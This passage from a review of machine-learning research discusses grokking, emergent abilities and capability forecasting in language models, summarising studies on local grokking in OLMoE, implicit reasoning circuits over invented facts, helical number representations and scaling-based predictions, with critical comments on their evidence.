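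They also tried to test the assumed frequencies. The average loss of the six smaller models gave an α of about 0.083, so the frequencies should fall with an exponent of about −1.08. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped those with similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate the same skill. In one group, the tokens all continued a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

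The two exponents imply very different models, even though they look close. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters with α = 0.083 and 18 times as many with α = 0.24. The measurement is therefore compatible with the hypothesis but is only a weak test of it.

Broad benchmarks also don't show whether models learn individual skills suddenly, because scores that combine many skills would improve smoothly either way. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) that found no sharp transition with size among 1,186 models on six benchmarks or 4,569 models on six harder ones. According to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), models learn many subtasks in parallel, so even a prediction that needs only one quantum (a discrete skill or piece of knowledge) can improve smoothly.

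### Late generalisation during pre-training

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports the most direct search for grokking in a full-sized language model. The study examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each input through only a few of them.

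Li and colleagues count a training passage as memorised once its loss has fallen below a threshold and stays close to its final value. They call it grokking when scores on related benchmark questions rise long after that. The questions covered mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. The researchers briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it.

The researchers found that the model memorised different groups of passages at different times, and that it learned to answer the questions matching each group some time after memorising it. In mathematics, this delay was longer for groups memorised later. They found no point at which the model as a whole grokked, and they call this pattern local grokking.

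This definition differs from the original, which compares training examples with unseen examples of the same task. A low loss also doesn't prove memorisation here because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may predict a passage accurately before being trained on it, by combining what it learned from other passages.

The jumps in accuracy are weak evidence because the researchers grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently. Accuracy within such a group has to rise steeply around that time, even if overall accuracy improves gradually. The remaining evidence is that benchmark scores kept improving after the loss on many passages had settled.

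Li and colleagues also looked for internal changes during this period by recording the sequence of experts each passage went through. After memorisation, the sequences for different passages became more alike, and the choice of experts changed more smoothly from layer to layer. Across the four subjects, the distance between sequences had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with test accuracy, and smoothness had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99. The correlation between training loss and test accuracy ranged from −0.07 to 0.79.

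These correlations include only checkpoints after accuracy had started rising steadily, and judging by the exact values of the rank correlations, there were probably just four to six checkpoints per subject. Almost any quantity that drifts steadily would correlate strongly with accuracy over so few points. The measures might help developers track an improvement with little computation, but this experiment doesn't show that they can predict one.

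### Reasoning over invented facts

Grokking in its original sense also appears when researchers train a language-model architecture on a small set of invented facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) generated 40,000 basic facts about 2,000 entities and trained an eight-layer transformer to combine them. For example, given that Anna's employer is Boreal and Boreal's home city is Oslo, the network had to answer that the home city of Anna's employer is Oslo, without writing down the intermediate step.

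In the main run, the training set contained 7.2 two-step facts for every basic fact available for combining. The network reached 99% training accuracy after about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on unseen two-step facts had never exceeded 9.2%, and it approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. With batches of 512, that much training takes over 1,100 passes through the data, so the experiment resembles modular addition much more than pre-training.

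The delay depended on the ratio of two-step to basic facts. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on unseen facts reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio hardly changed the relative timing. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the distribution of the data matters, rather than its size.

They explain this with the efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues. Memorising N basic facts and φ times as many two-step facts means storing (1 + φ)N facts. A circuit that looks up one fact and then another stores at most 2N, because it keeps one copy for each step. At φ = 7.2, the circuit stores at most 2N facts instead of 8.2N, and the ratio between these does not depend on N. In modular addition with a fixed p, a larger training set also contains more pairs per number, so explanations based on size and on ratio make the same prediction.

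To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues swapped internal states between inputs and checked whether the answer changed. The lower layers looked up the first fact and passed its result, called the bridge (Boreal in the example), to the upper layers, which looked up the second fact. During grokking, the bridge's influence on the answer grew considerably.

The circuit also explains why the network failed to combine some facts. The researchers set aside 5% of the basic facts, which the network saw in training only individually. It never learned to combine these, even after 2 million steps, because nothing in training had led it to store a copy of them in the upper layers. When the task was to compare two entities, for instance by age, the network looked up both facts in the same layers and could use the set-aside facts too. A network can therefore be highly accurate on unseen combinations of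 some facts and still fail to apply the same rule to other facts it has learned.

The approach may extend beyond invented facts. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Abramov and colleagues (2025) produced grokking on multi-step, real-world questions by adding facts to the training data.

### Transfer to new facts

If grokking teaches a network to reason, the network should be able to apply that skill to facts it learns later. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* with transformers that reuse the same layers, so one copy of a fact can serve both steps. They used the same kind of data, and their test combinations included the set-aside 5%.

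The researchers use "grokking" in its original sense. They also checked whether the bridge could be read from the middle layers by applying the output weights there. In the ordinary run, the network fitted its training data by about step 100,000 and learned to produce the right bridge over the next 200,000 steps. Its accuracy on the set-aside facts levelled off only after a million steps.

The wait was avoidable. When He and colleagues added training questions that used each set-aside fact in both positions, the network produced the bridge for every correct answer within 300,000 steps. They infer that the network learns the route through the bridge early in training for other facts, and that grokking slowly connects the set-aside facts to it.

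When the added questions used the set-aside facts only in the second position, accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but the bridge didn't appear in the middle layers. He and colleagues call this fake grokking. Their reading method could miss a bridge that the network stores in another form. But these networks also behaved differently on new facts, which suggests the difference is real.

For that test, they fine-tuned the networks on 2,000 new facts, along with 8,000 old ones and their combinations. Networks with the proper circuit could quickly use a new fact as the first step. When the new fact was the second step, they often found the right bridge but still failed to answer. Networks with fake grokking learned the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. So even a proper circuit transfers only partly, at least in this architecture, and the shape of the accuracy curve doesn't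 show whether a circuit will transfer at all.

### An early change in a small language model

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* looks for abrupt changes during training on ordinary text. It describes a model with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write one character at a time from about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of the correctly spelled words it produced began to rise from about 1.5 to about 2.5 characters. The number of different misspelled words peaked at about the same time and then collapsed. Five runs with different random starts gave similar results.

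The paper presents this change as a parallel to grokking. It isn't grokking in the original sense, because it came well before the training loss had settled, and the experiment has no phase in which the model had fitted its training text but failed on unseen text.

It is also subject to metric effects. A word counts as correct only if every character fits, and such exact-match scores can make steady progress look sudden. All the measures depend on sorting words into correct and incorrect, so their agreement is weaker evidence of an abrupt change inside the model than it seems.

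### Circles in ordinary addition

The circle algorithm has a counterpart in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add whole numbers below 100. They found that the models represent each number by its position on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a straight line, which together form a helix. Their interventions on the models' internal states indicate that this representation helps produce the answers, and they propose that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm.

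In 37 + 48, for example, the two numbers are at 7/10 and 8/10 of a turn on the circle with period 10. These add up to 15/10 of a turn, which is the position of 5, so the answer ends in 5. The circle with period 100 puts the answer near 85, and the two circles together single out 85. The straight line can distinguish 85 from 185, which have the same position on all four circles.

The network for p = 113 does not need such a line, because its sums wrap around. Its frequencies also differ from one random start to the next, whereas the language models' periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit decimal notation. The network is also much better understood than the language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine exactly how those models combine the two helices into a third.

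Longer sums appear to involve another process. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work by Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models add multi-digit numbers one digit at a time and keep the partial results in their hidden states. The toy network therefore seems to have revealed part of how language models do arithmetic, but not all of it. The similarity also does not show whether the language models acquired their circles suddenly.

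### A fragile state and a proof of concept

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum described the circle algorithm in a 2022 post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, before the fuller paper appeared. In a later comment on the post, Nanda cautions that people overrate its relevance to how language models learn. He regards grokking as a fragile state that requires the right settings and very long training on the same data. The network generalises at once if it has slightly more data, and only memorises if it has slightly less.

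The evidence mostly supports him on the delay. It disappears in modular addition when the training fraction is larger, and in Wang and colleagues' networks when the training data include enough two-step facts. Varma and colleagues' very long runs showed that the lower limit is less firm, and Manir and Rupa's transformer grokked over a wide range of weight decay values.

Nanda also warns that interpreting even a one-layer language model is far harder than interpreting the modular addition network. His methods relied on Fourier analysis, which suits this task but helps little with most others. He sees grokking as a hint that models learn individual circuits suddenly, as in the quantisation model, but wants much more evidence from real models. Something like reasoning would probably involve many circuits, each with its own transition, so he doesn't expect a model to grok reasoning all at once.

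He values the work chiefly as proof that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. It also matters to the debate about sudden abilities, because the generalising solution grew for thousands of epochs while test performance stayed flat. This shows that something relevant can be changing inside a model even when its score isn't. But one well-understood case can't establish how often this happens in language models, where most tests have no known algorithm to look for.

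### Forecasting jumps

Work on small networks has so far contributed more to the idea of forecasting than to actual forecasts. Its most accurate predictions are about when a network will grok, and they require measurements from earlier runs of a similar network. Restricted loss can be calculated only once training has finished. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reviews forecasts for language models, but none of them uses a measure of this kind. They rely mainly on continuous scores, training loss or fine-tuning.

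One approach is to measure very low success rates. Hu and colleagues (2023) let models attempt a problem many times, so that a success rate of one in 10,000 no longer looked like zero. They could then fit a curve to the results from small models and extend it to larger ones, though only up to 2.4 billion parameters.

Another group, also Chen and colleagues (2024), predicted a model's pre-training loss from its training computation, then its task performance from that loss. The survey gives relative errors of about 5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 13-billion-parameter one, much lower than the errors from predicting performance directly from computation. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage the task without fine-tuning. Their method works for models up to about four times the scale of those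 they tested, so it gives only a little advance warning.

Forecasts get worse when the new case differs from the old ones. Ye and colleagues (2023) predicted BIG-Bench results from records of earlier experiments and explained over 95% of the variance in randomly held-out results. Their accuracy fell for unseen combinations of model family and task, and emergent abilities were harder to predict than others. Schaeffer and colleagues later traced part of the difficulty to multiple-choice scoring, because the probabilities of the wrong options don't follow simple trends as models grow.

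Training loss can also be a poor guide to capability. Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one only on Basque text and the other on Basque text mixed with 20% English. Both ended up predicting Basque text almost equally well. Yet the copy trained with some English jumped by eight points on Basque test questions between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other copy's score never rose sharply.

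According to the survey, other measures showed the difference earlier. Within 2,000 steps, the Basque-only copy lost most of its ability to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. Its probabilities for right and wrong answers also began to converge immediately, but this changed which answer it chose only around step 3,000. Much as in modular addition, a continuous change came before a visible one, although here the change was for the worse. The researchers already knew about the difference and found these signs while looking for its cause, so they had not predicted it.

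The quantisation model suggests that if a skill takes a certain number of examples to learn, counting how often the training text requires that skill should indicate how much text is enough. Michaud and colleagues propose this forecast but do not try it on a language model. Their assumptions also imply that the rarest skill, or quantum, that a model of size N can learn has a frequency proportional to N^(−(α + 1)).

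Gu and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for facts from a different argument, in which training devotes a model's limited capacity to whatever lowers the loss most. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the formula held for invented biographies and for facts from Wikipedia, across several model families. With α = 0.083, a model ten times as large would learn facts about 12 times as rare. Below the threshold, a model learned almost nothing from the biographies even when each fact appeared thousands of times, and the transition was also visible in the continuous validation loss. The formula gives the most specific of these forecasts, since it predicts which facts a model of a given size will know. Facts are easy to count, but to apply the method to a skill such as planning or writing secure code, a forecaster would first have to decide which training passages exercise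 that skill.
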